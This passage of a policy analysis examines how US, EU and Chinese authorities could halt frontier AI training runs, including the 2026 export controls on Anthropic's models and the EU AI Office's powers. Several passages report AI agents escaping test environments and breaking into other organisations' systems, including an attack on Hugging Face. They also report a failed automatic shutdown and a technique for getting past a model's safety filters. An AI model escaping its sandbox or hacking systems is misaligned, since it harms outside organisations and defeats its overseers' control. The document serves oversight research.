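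The letter barred foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from using the models, but it did not bar Americans. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality that evening, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

The models came back in two stages. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence. Fable 5 stayed unavailable until the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Mythos 5 was the less protected model, but the department knew who would be using it and could not know who would be using Fable 5.

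Anthropic promised to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on standards for its releases, and report malicious activity. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) adds that the company trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, points out that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal.

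### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which notifies one company that it needs an export licence for a named item. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese customers.

The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, according to a Mondaq article by the law firm Mayer Brown. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground fits the order badly, because a rule about those countries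 does little to justify a ban on a programmer in Canada.

Both grounds also depend on treating the use of a model as an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it. But a customer who queries Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and companies have relied on those opinions since. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would be unnecessary if the bureau already had power over remote use.

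The government's best reply is that a foreign laboratory could use the model's answers for distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* persuasively counters that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls the government's legal framework "facially plausible". He suggests that some of a model's answers could count as controlled technology, for example if they helped someone build hacking tools. That would justify blocking those answers, but to justify blocking every foreign user, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work.

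No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the 2018 Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)). A week later the department lifted the controls, ending most of what Legion wanted a judge to undo. The 2018 Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to show that officials exceeded their powers or broke the Constitution.

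### The case for the order and the case against

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public defence of the controls. He said that a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable 5's filters, that the result made a cyber weapon usable, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*. Officials may also have acted because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, a suspicion described by a person familiar with the matter in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic says officials never raised this in the talks about the order.

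The public evidence for the directive is thin. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic later found that older and weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the one attack demonstration. The company had an obvious interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, also thought the response was out of proportion, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

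Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call. Asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says the centre tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is right, the department's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards whose supposed failure prompted the order.

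The department never published a test that Fable 5 had failed. An administration official told Axios that no other model had reached the bar set by Mythos, but nobody outside the government could see what that bar was. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other companies' models had the same abilities and whether he had followed the 2018 Act's procedures for consulting other agencies and the public (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5* (2026)). Kessler told the committee that an is-informed letter doesn't need other departments' approval.

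Based on public information, the order looks like an overreaction to a minor flaw. Suspected Chinese access would be a better reason, but the government would have to prove it if a court asked.

### What the letter could do to a training run

The June order shows that Washington can get a model switched off quickly. If an order had stopped a training run on 10,000 chips about a day after the first warning, the company would have completed only about 3.5 × 10^23 operations by then, or 3.5 per cent of a 10^25 run. The Commerce Department didn't need inspectors, because the company risked losing customers and its officers risked prison, so it carried out the order itself.

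But a run inside the United States has no foreign users to cut off. The department could require a licence before foreign nationals on the staff worked with the weights. Rozenshtein considers this the cleanest use of export law because the weights are the technology itself. The requirement would slow a company that relies on foreign engineers, perhaps badly, but citizens and permanent residents could continue the run. It might also exclude the people best able to fix whatever worried the government.

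Even for a released model, the shutdown depended on Anthropic being unable to tell Americans from foreigners. A company that checked customers' passports at signup could obey an identical letter and keep serving Americans. If a company kept its best model for internal use, it would have no customers to lose.

Export law would be more useful against an American company that tried to avoid a domestic ban by training abroad. To train in Norway, for example, it would have to send its code there, along with any existing weights it wanted to build on. Sending them would be an export under any reading of the law, but the department would first have to place them under export controls. The bureau has asked to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, but it would need different staff to track file transfers instead of physical shipments.

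The letter may have its greatest effect on companies that never receive one. Kessler told the committee that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the supposedly voluntary process in Executive Order 14409. Later in June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Lawyers and policy analysts, including Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, now call this de facto licensing, by which they mean control over releases. The same pressure might persuade a company to delay a training run, but only while the company valued the government's goodwill more than finishing the model.

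### Four other powers

| Power | Who would act | Time to a first order | Reach over a domestic run |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The president, then usually the Treasury | Hours | Only where a foreigner has an interest in the property involved |
| Defense Production Act | The president, usually through the Commerce Department | Days | Could divert chips, but not ban training |
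| Court injunction | The Justice Department and a federal judge | Hours to weeks | Only if the run breaks an existing law |
| Contract conditions | Any agency that buys AI | At once to cancel, months to write new terms | Only companies that want the business |

**Emergency economic powers.** The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) is the basis for most American sanctions. After declaring an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad, the president can prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Large AI companies often have foreign investors, so government lawyers could argue that a training run uses such property. It would be much harder to argue that the threat is foreign when an American company is building the model at home. The lawyers could cite the risk that China will steal the weights, but a judge might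 ask why the government stopped the training instead of protecting the weights.

Congress also barred the president from using this Act to restrict the import or export of "informational materials", and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that limit to block Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A developer could cite the limit to defend publishing or selling a model abroad, but it is less relevant to training. Courts have also become less willing to read the Act broadly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under it, and he ended them the same day, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Supreme Court Strikes Down IEEPA Tariffs*. The Act's text supports a ban on a transaction more directly than it supports a tariff, but the Harvard essay still describes sanctions law as a weaker basis than export law for the June order.

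The Defense Production Act of 1950 mostly compels companies to act, but the president could use it to stop a training run indirectly. It lets him prioritize military orders and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense, so he could order a cloud company to give defense work priority on the 10,000 chips involved. The government would need real work for those chips, because a judge could recognize a sham order. The developer could also look for other chips. The maximum criminal penalty under the Act is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. A run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, so only the threat of prison would deter the developer.

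Officials seem to think they can use the Act to threaten companies. Attack of the Fanboy's *Did the Pentagon consider using the Defense Production Act* relays a *Washington Post* report that Pentagon leaders discussed using it in November to press Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang. One official said the Act could force the company to shift production to military projects. The Pentagon denies the discussion took place. Most of the Act's powers are temporary, and if they lapsed, a president could not simply act without them. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

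A federal judge could order a training run stopped, but the government would have to name the law the run would break, and no federal statute forbids training a large model. A judge can grant a temporary restraining order within hours. An order issued without hearing the other side normally lasts up to 14 days, about half of a month-long run. A longer injunction requires a hearing and evidence.

The government might use the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private person works it out, and lets the attorney general ask a court to prevent a breach. In 1979 a judge used the Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case about six months later, after another publication had printed similar material. Government lawyers could try the same approach against a model that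 had learned to design a nuclear weapon, but they would need test results showing that it had, and those would come from a late training checkpoint at the earliest.

Computer-crime law is another possibility, since agents broke into other companies' systems during training and tests in 2026. But most of the relevant offences require intent or knowledge, and developers can plausibly say they did not intend the break-ins. An injunction would also probably target the hacking. A judge might order a developer to cut its training environment off from the internet, and the run could then continue.

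**Contract conditions.** The government could refuse to buy from any company that trains above a threshold. This condition would cover training anywhere, and it would need no new law if it were reasonably connected to what the agency is buying. But companies could easily refuse it, because the contracts are small compared with what the companies are worth. In 2025 the Defense Department offered four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic's latest valuation, in June, was more than $900 billion.

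The administration tried a much harsher version on 27 February and 3 March, when Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors and all supply Anthropic's models to customers. If they had been forced to drop Anthropic completely, the company could have lost many of the chips it trains on. This measure comes closer than any other on this list to stopping a training run, and it would not have needed on-site inspections.

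The government's ban on Anthropic didn't survive in court. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). In her order, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she called the government's written justification "slim". She took officials' complaints about the company's "arrogance" as a sign that they wanted to punish a critic, and wrote that national security is "not a blank check" for doing so (Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026)). But an appeals court upheld a separate designation that lets the Defense Department remove Anthropic's products from its own systems, according to Harris and Cho, in *US Federal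 Government And Anthropic*. The government would have had a better case for the wider ban if officials had acted on test results and had not insulted the company.

### Would a ban survive the Constitution?

A developer would probably argue that training a model is a form of speech, because a language model learns from text and produces more of it. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code. The government would reply that it is regulating what people do with machines, whatever text is involved. Courts are more lenient with rules of that kind. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. The Court assumed that the law affected speech, but gave considerable weight to Congress's view of the security risk.

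A compute threshold should hold up well against a First Amendment challenge because it doesn't depend on content. A ban on models that are good at manipulating people would be more vulnerable, since officials would be judging a system by the effect of its words. A ban on publishing weights would be the hardest to defend, because judges are especially suspicious of orders that stop publication in advance.

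The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. A company barred from training a frontier model on its chips could still rent them out for other work, so it would probably recover little. Its claim would be stronger if the government destroyed weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, but the Supreme Court has sometimes allowed destruction without payment. In 1928 it let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that were spreading a disease to apple orchards, without paying for the value lost. A developer that won would normally get money rather than permission to resume training.

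The most serious challenge may be procedural, because the Constitution generally entitles a company to notice and a chance to respond before the government deprives it of property. Waiting a month for a hearing would defeat a ban, but Congress dealt with the same problem in coal mining. Under a 1977 law, a federal inspector who finds an imminent danger at a surface mine can stop work on the spot. The operator can then ask for temporary relief, and the government must decide within five days. The mining industry sued, and the Supreme Court upheld the arrangement in 1981.

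### What a statute would have to add

A similar power for training runs would fill most of the gap. Congress would have to forbid the training itself, including runs for internal use, and let a named official halt a run on evidence of a breach. The company could demand a decision within five days. Leaving 10,000 chips idle for those five days would cost about $2.4 million at the same assumed price, and the statute could provide compensation if the official was wrong. The official should also be able to send the order to the cloud company, which can cut off the machines if the developer refuses.

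The statute would also need a published standard that applied to every company. A few days before he received Lutnick's letter, Amodei himself called for a government power to block dangerous models, but with safeguards against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Those safeguards would help the government in court, because the February measures failed partly due to evidence of a grudge.

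Two bills would supply some of the missing powers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would add licences and inspections. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the cybersecurity agency CISA order frontier laboratories to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI's failed automatic shutdown in September is a good argument for that bill, but a switch only helps if someone has the authority to order its use. State transparency laws such as California's don't let any official halt a training run.

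## What can the EU AI Office do?

Unlike the United States, the European Union has a law for supervising companies that build frontier models. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission, through its AI Office, demand documents from these companies, test their models, order them to withdraw a model from sale, and fine them. AISI and CAISI have no such powers. But the Act mainly regulates models that companies sell or offer in Europe, and a ban on training would have to stop some models long before they are sold or offered.

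### Staff and outside experts

The AI Office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). A ban would rely mostly on two of the teams. The AI safety team, with 38 people, examines how developers of the most advanced models manage risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The regulation and compliance team has 34. Earlier in the year, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, told the European Parliament that more than 40 people worked in AI safety, most with technical backgrounds, according to *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). Even that higher figure is less than half of AISI's technical staff.

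The Commission has proposed adding 38 posts, subject to funding in the 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission has already advertised contract jobs in both teams. The new posts would bring the two teams from 72 people to about 110, well short of the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommends for supervising models by 2030.

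A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office's staff. Under Article 90, the panel can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk category. The Commission can then use any of its powers over models to investigate. The panel can also ask the Commission to demand information from a developer. Under a ban, this would give experts outside the civil service a formal way to raise an alarm, although they would first have to hear about a secret training run.

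The Commission can also appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises the detailed rules, which came into force on 10 August. The Commission's draft of those rules listed model weights and hosting infrastructure among the things evaluators could ask to see, according to the law firm CMS. If the final version kept that list, evaluators could get more from a closed model's developer than AISI usually does. But suitable experts are hard to find. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) calls the pool of qualified independent evaluators even thinner than the office's own staff. Some of the best already work with OpenAI or Anthropic as embedded evaluators, which may make them unsuitable for judging the same companies for a regulator.

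Computing power is a smaller problem. JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany, has about 24,000 chips roughly equivalent to H100s. It could repeat a 29-hour sample of a month-long run on 10,000 chips in about 12 hours, if the office could persuade its operators to clear the machine of other work.

### The powers, article by article

| Article | What the Commission can do | What it needs first |
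|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | A written request with a purpose, a legal basis and a deadline |
| 92 | Test a model, with access to it and its source code | Consultation with the member states, and either insufficient information or a systemic risk to investigate |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raised serious concern |
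| 101 | Fine a developer | Preliminary findings and a hearing |

**Demanding information.** Article 91 lets the Commission request developers' compute records and anything else it needs to check compliance. But the Commission can send these requests only to the model's provider, so it can't use Article 91 to check a developer's compute figure against the records of the cloud company that rented out the chips. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports a related complaint from several civil society groups, who wrote in an open letter to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The groups asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results.

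Before the AI Office evaluates a model under Article 92, it must consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Board met on 18 November and expects to meet again in early March, which leaves enough time for three consecutive training runs of a month each. The office could presumably consult the Board in writing between meetings, and it would have to do so under a ban.

Article 92 lets the Commission request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, but not enter a building. Legislators gave the office a right of entry when they amended the Act in July 2026, but only for AI systems, which are products such as chatbots. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the new text. If a company builds both a model and the chatbot that runs on it, the office can inspect the company's premises to check the chatbot.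 It can also order the company to keep its records, and charge a daily penalty while the company refuses to cooperate. Anything the office learned could probably support a case about the underlying model, because the amended Act requires only that such information be used to enforce the Act. But an inspector checking a chatbot would have no right to search the cluster where the company was training the model's successor.

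**Ordering changes.** Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative. It can require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk in the EU. It can also require the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

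The first measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the extra safety duties for the most advanced models. The Commission can fine a company for neglecting those duties, but it would probably have to either evaluate the model before ordering the company to reduce the danger or move straight to restricting the model's sale.

The Commission can fine a company if it shows that the company acted intentionally or negligently, but it can't imprison anyone. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 sets the same maximum for withholding information or access, although Christoph gives 1 per cent. He estimates that 3 per cent of the turnover of Google's owner, Alphabet, would exceed €9 billion. For any company with a turnover below €500 million, the limit is €15 million, only a little more than the assumed cost of renting the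 chips for a run of 10^25 operations. A small, well-funded developer could treat that fine as part of the cost of the run.

### Hearings and courts

Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings, let it see the file and allow it to respond in writing. A company facing an order under Article 93 also has the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product checks, which normally give it at least ten working days to respond. If the matter is urgent, officials can act first and hear the company afterwards.

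The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company can also ask the EU courts to annul an order, but it has to obey the order in the meantime unless a judge suspends it. This would favour the Commission in a dispute over a month-long training run, because the order would probably outlast the run.

The rules for models do not let the Commission issue a temporary order while it investigates, although the Digital Services Act lets it do so for large online platforms. Suppose a company starts a 29-day run above the 10^25 threshold and notifies the Commission on day 14, the last permitted day if it learned only at the start how big the run would be. The office demands information at once and gets it on day 21. It consults the Board, receives a checkpoint on day 24 and finishes testing on day 27. If the company then gets ten working days to reply, the Commission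 can issue its order on day 41, twelve days after the run ended. If the Commission treats the case as urgent, it has two days to act before the run ends. If the run lasted three months, the order could come about seven weeks before the end, but only if everyone worked this fast, which is unlikely.

### Could the office stop a training run?

No measure in Article 93 mentions training. Restricting, withdrawing and recalling a model all concern its availability on the market, and a half-trained model hasn't been placed on the market. The Commission's best argument for stopping a training run would rest on its power to require "mitigation measures", which Article 93 doesn't limit to the market. If testers found that an unfinished model was learning to break out of its test environment, the Commission could argue that the only adequate mitigation was to stop training it.

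The developer's lawyers would start with Article 2(8), which excludes from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is placed on the market or put into service. They could also cite the Act's definitions, under which a provider is someone who develops a model and places it on the market, and a general-purpose model doesn't include one still in research, development or prototyping. On this reading, a company that is still training a model isn't yet its provider, so the Commission can't give it orders about that model.

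The Commission would reply that two of the Act's duties make no sense if it applies only from a model's launch. Developers sometimes have to notify the Commission before a training run reaches the threshold, and Article 55 requires them to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The Commission's 2025 guidelines therefore count a model's life from the start of its main pre-training run. Virkkunen has also said that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

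However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and EU judges expect a penalty to have a clear legal basis. The developer could also point to the order of the measures in Article 93. Legislators listed recall last, as the most drastic step, so it would be odd if the milder-sounding power to require mitigation let officials forbid a company to build the model at all.

A court could reconcile these provisions by holding that a company that intends to sell a model in Europe must do its safety work during training, but that the Commission cannot halt the training run. The Commission could fine the company after launch if it had skipped that work. This seems the most likely outcome, but no court has ruled on the question.

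The exclusion for development doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", so the Commission might argue that it ended when OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. That argument is weak, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned the attack. The exclusion also ends when a company puts a model into service, which can include using it for the company's own work in the EU. If staff in Paris used an unreleased model to write the company's software, the Commission would have a much better claim over the model, but the main training run would already be over.

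The office has two indirect ways to stop a training run. One is to warn the company that the Commission will keep the finished model off the European market if the run continues. Article 93 clearly allows that restriction, and the threat would matter to any developer that needs European customers.

The office's other option is a voluntary commitment. Most leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a code of practice under the Act, though Meta has not and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. If the office persuaded a company during talks to promise a pause, the Commission could make that promise legally binding under Article 93(3), which covers commitments to reduce a systemic risk. Article 101 doesn't expressly list a broken commitment among the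 grounds for a fine, as the new rules for AI systems do, so the Commission would have to argue that the breach fell under a more general ground.

The office's powers apply to companies. A government could train a model for its armed forces without involving the office, because the Act leaves national security to the member states and excludes systems used only for military or defence purposes.

### A run in Texas, never sold in Europe

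The Act's duties depend on whether a model is offered on the European market, not on where it is trained, so the AI Office has almost no power over a company that trains a model in Texas or Finland and never offers it in Europe. A European ban built on the present Act could therefore miss a training run in a European data centre.

The office could try two arguments. The first is that the company's private use of the model is essential to a product it sells in Europe, which would bring the model under the Act. Suppose the company keeps its large Texan model private but uses it to write the training text for a small model that it sells in Europe. The office could call the large model essential, since the small one would not exist without it. The company would reply that its European customers use only the small model, which runs without the large one. The question matters for a ban because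 a developer could use this method to profit from a forbidden model without releasing it.

The second argument is that the model's output reaches Europe. The Act covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output used in the EU, such as a Texan system that writes reports for a bank in Milan. But this clause concerns systems and the companies that use them, so it wouldn't clearly trigger the duties that apply to models, and it doesn't provide for stopping a training run.

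Even if the office won, its officials could not enter the site in Texas. The Commission could fine the company and collect the money from its European assets, which would matter far more to Google than to a laboratory with no European customers. To stop the run, the office would need American officials to act, and they would need an American law authorizing them to do so.

### What the office has done since August

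The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the office had no formal powers during the first year of the rules on models and relied on technical compliance dialogues with developers, which remain its "first tool of choice". Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they secure their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. More than 30 other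 requests, about copyright, went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks.

According to Mätzler, each request was titled "Simple request for information". The title is confusing because the new rules for AI systems let a company decline a "simple request", but Article 91 requires a model's provider to answer.

On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. It asked how many there had been, which models were involved, which incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall view and had learned of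 some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. The office had much the same trouble as the Australian government, even though it has a legal right to incident reports.

She also said that the office was still analysing the answers to its August requests. At least ten weeks had passed since it sent the requests, enough time for two month-long runs. By early December the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation, an order or a fine against any model developer.

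The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests how long the later steps could take. It opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023, within months of the rules taking effect for the largest platforms, and fined it €120 million two years later. Christoph considers these early cases useful anyway, because platforms took the law more seriously once the Commission began to ask questions and publish preliminary findings. Such pressure can improve a company's safety procedures over several years, but it is much less useful against a training run due to end within a month.

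Political pressure could slow the office further. It is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, so the commissioners who would approve a fine on an American developer also handle the EU's trade relations with Washington. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that the EU would pay "a very big price". The open letter's signatories want EU leaders to back the office through every stage of enforcement, up to removing a model from the market.

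### Adding a ban to the Act

The EU could ban a kind of AI by adding it to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, as it recently did with systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. Selling these systems, putting them into service or using them has been illegal since 2 December, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The AI Office and national authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, more than double the maximum for breaking the rules on models. Legislators made the change through a package of amendments that the Commission proposed in November 2025 and that became law the following July.

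Superintelligence could be added to the same list, which the Commission must review every year. But those prohibitions apply to selling, putting into service and using a system, so a company could still train one. To ban training, legislators would have to remove large training runs from the exclusion for development work and define a provider as anyone who starts such a run, whether or not they plan to sell the result in Europe. The office would also need the power to enter data centres, demand records from cloud companies and order a halt before a hearing. The Commission must report by August 2028 on whether the office has enough powers and staff. Legislators could make these changes then, but AI is developing too fast for them to wait that long.

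## What can China's regulators do?

China requires companies to seek approval before they offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, by assessing the service against a national standard and filing it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The European Union can order a company to withdraw a model from sale, but it doesn't require approval before launch. Chinese officials mainly check finished products for illegal content, and a company that trains a model only for its own use has nothing to file. To stop that company, the state would have to use other laws or its influence over Chinese business.

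### Who does what

The CAC is a government regulator and also, under a second name, the office of a Communist Party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. It leads on public AI services but shares AI regulation with many other bodies. Seven authorities jointly issued the main binding rules, the 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026). The table lists the bodies that would matter most to a ban.

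| Body | Work on AI | What it could add to a ban |
|---|---|---|
| CAC and its local offices | Files public AI services and punishes illegal content | Records of more than 1,000 services, and power to suspend them |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Oversees telecoms, computing infrastructure and the testing institute CAICT | Knowledge of data centres |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Sets research policy; helps to draft AI export rules | Contacts with laboratories |
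| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police; inspects networks | Entry to premises; arrests |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Plans the economy; is preparing AI legislation | Power over large projects and foreign deals |
| Ministry of Commerce | Controls exports | A draft list of restricted AI |
| TC260, a standards committee | Writes cybersecurity and AI safety standards | The tests themselves |
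| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Links research institutions and represents them abroad | University researchers |

Institutes attached to these bodies do much of the state's testing. TC260 recently set up an AI safety working group, whose leaders come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the national cyber emergency centre, CAICT, a police research institute and a state centre that tests technology for security flaws. *AI Safety in China #26*, a newsletter from the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, covers the group in detail. Comparing the institutes' total staff with AISI's would be misleading, because most of them do a lot of other work. CAICT, for example, also studies telecoms and industrial policy.

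CnAISDA, China's official counterpart to AISI, appeared in February 2025, days before an international AI summit in Paris, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Its Chinese name means "network", and AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes a coalition of existing institutions whose official address and phone number are at Tsinghua University. Leading Chinese researchers created it, according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) in *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, so it can call on good people, but it is not a government agency and can't give companies orders. It may not even keep its international role. In *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, Geopolitechs expects a new Shanghai-based body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, to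 replace it as China's main voice on AI safety.

### How a company files a chatbot

A Chinese company that has trained a language model must file before launching a chatbot if the service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, which includes most public chatbots. The same duty applies to a company that fine-tunes someone else's model or runs one on its own servers, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by the consultancy AppInChina. A company that only passes its customers' questions to a model already on file needs a simpler local registration. China is stricter about fine-tuning than the EU, which normally ignores a modification that uses less than a third of the original training compute.

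The company files its algorithm with the central CAC and its generative AI service with the provincial office (Yin, Deng and colleagues, *Cybersecurity 2026*). According to ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the algorithm registry began in March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, with the software that chooses what people see in a news or video feed, and it gave providers ten working days after launch to report. But for generative AI, the company has to complete the safety assessment before launch.

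The company can run that assessment itself. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* sets out the method, and a national standard based on it followed in 2025. Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* lists 31 risks in five categories, ranging from challenges to the political system to discrimination and breaches of privacy. A company may not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of the source's content is illegal or harmful. To test the finished model, the company prepares at least 2,000 questions. It also prepares 500 requests that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, according to a compliance guide by Tech Jacks Solutions. The last group detects models that refuse everything to avoid giving a prohibited answer.

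The pass marks in TC260's 2024 requirements are better suited to testing content than to testing for danger. At least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the forbidden requests. If a model refuses 95 per cent of the time and each attempt is independent, someone who asks 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one answer. A regulator might accept that risk for political satire, but not for instructions on growing a dangerous virus.

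Companies usually consult the provincial office informally before they submit their report. Officials then review the documents and, by companies' accounts, ask the model their own questions. They see its answers and the company's description of the training, but they don't normally receive the weights. Lawyers who prepare filings say the form also covers computing resources, so the CAC may already have rough training figures for many Chinese services. The process is hard to describe exactly because it keeps changing, and ChinaTalk's sources called the procedures poorly formalised.

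China's filing system handles many generative AI services. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives a total of 302 at the end of 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total was 1,245, plus 955 applications that use a model already on file, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The CAC added 133 services in September and October, about three every working day. These figures count services, so one model can appear several times. They also don't show the number of companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) points out.

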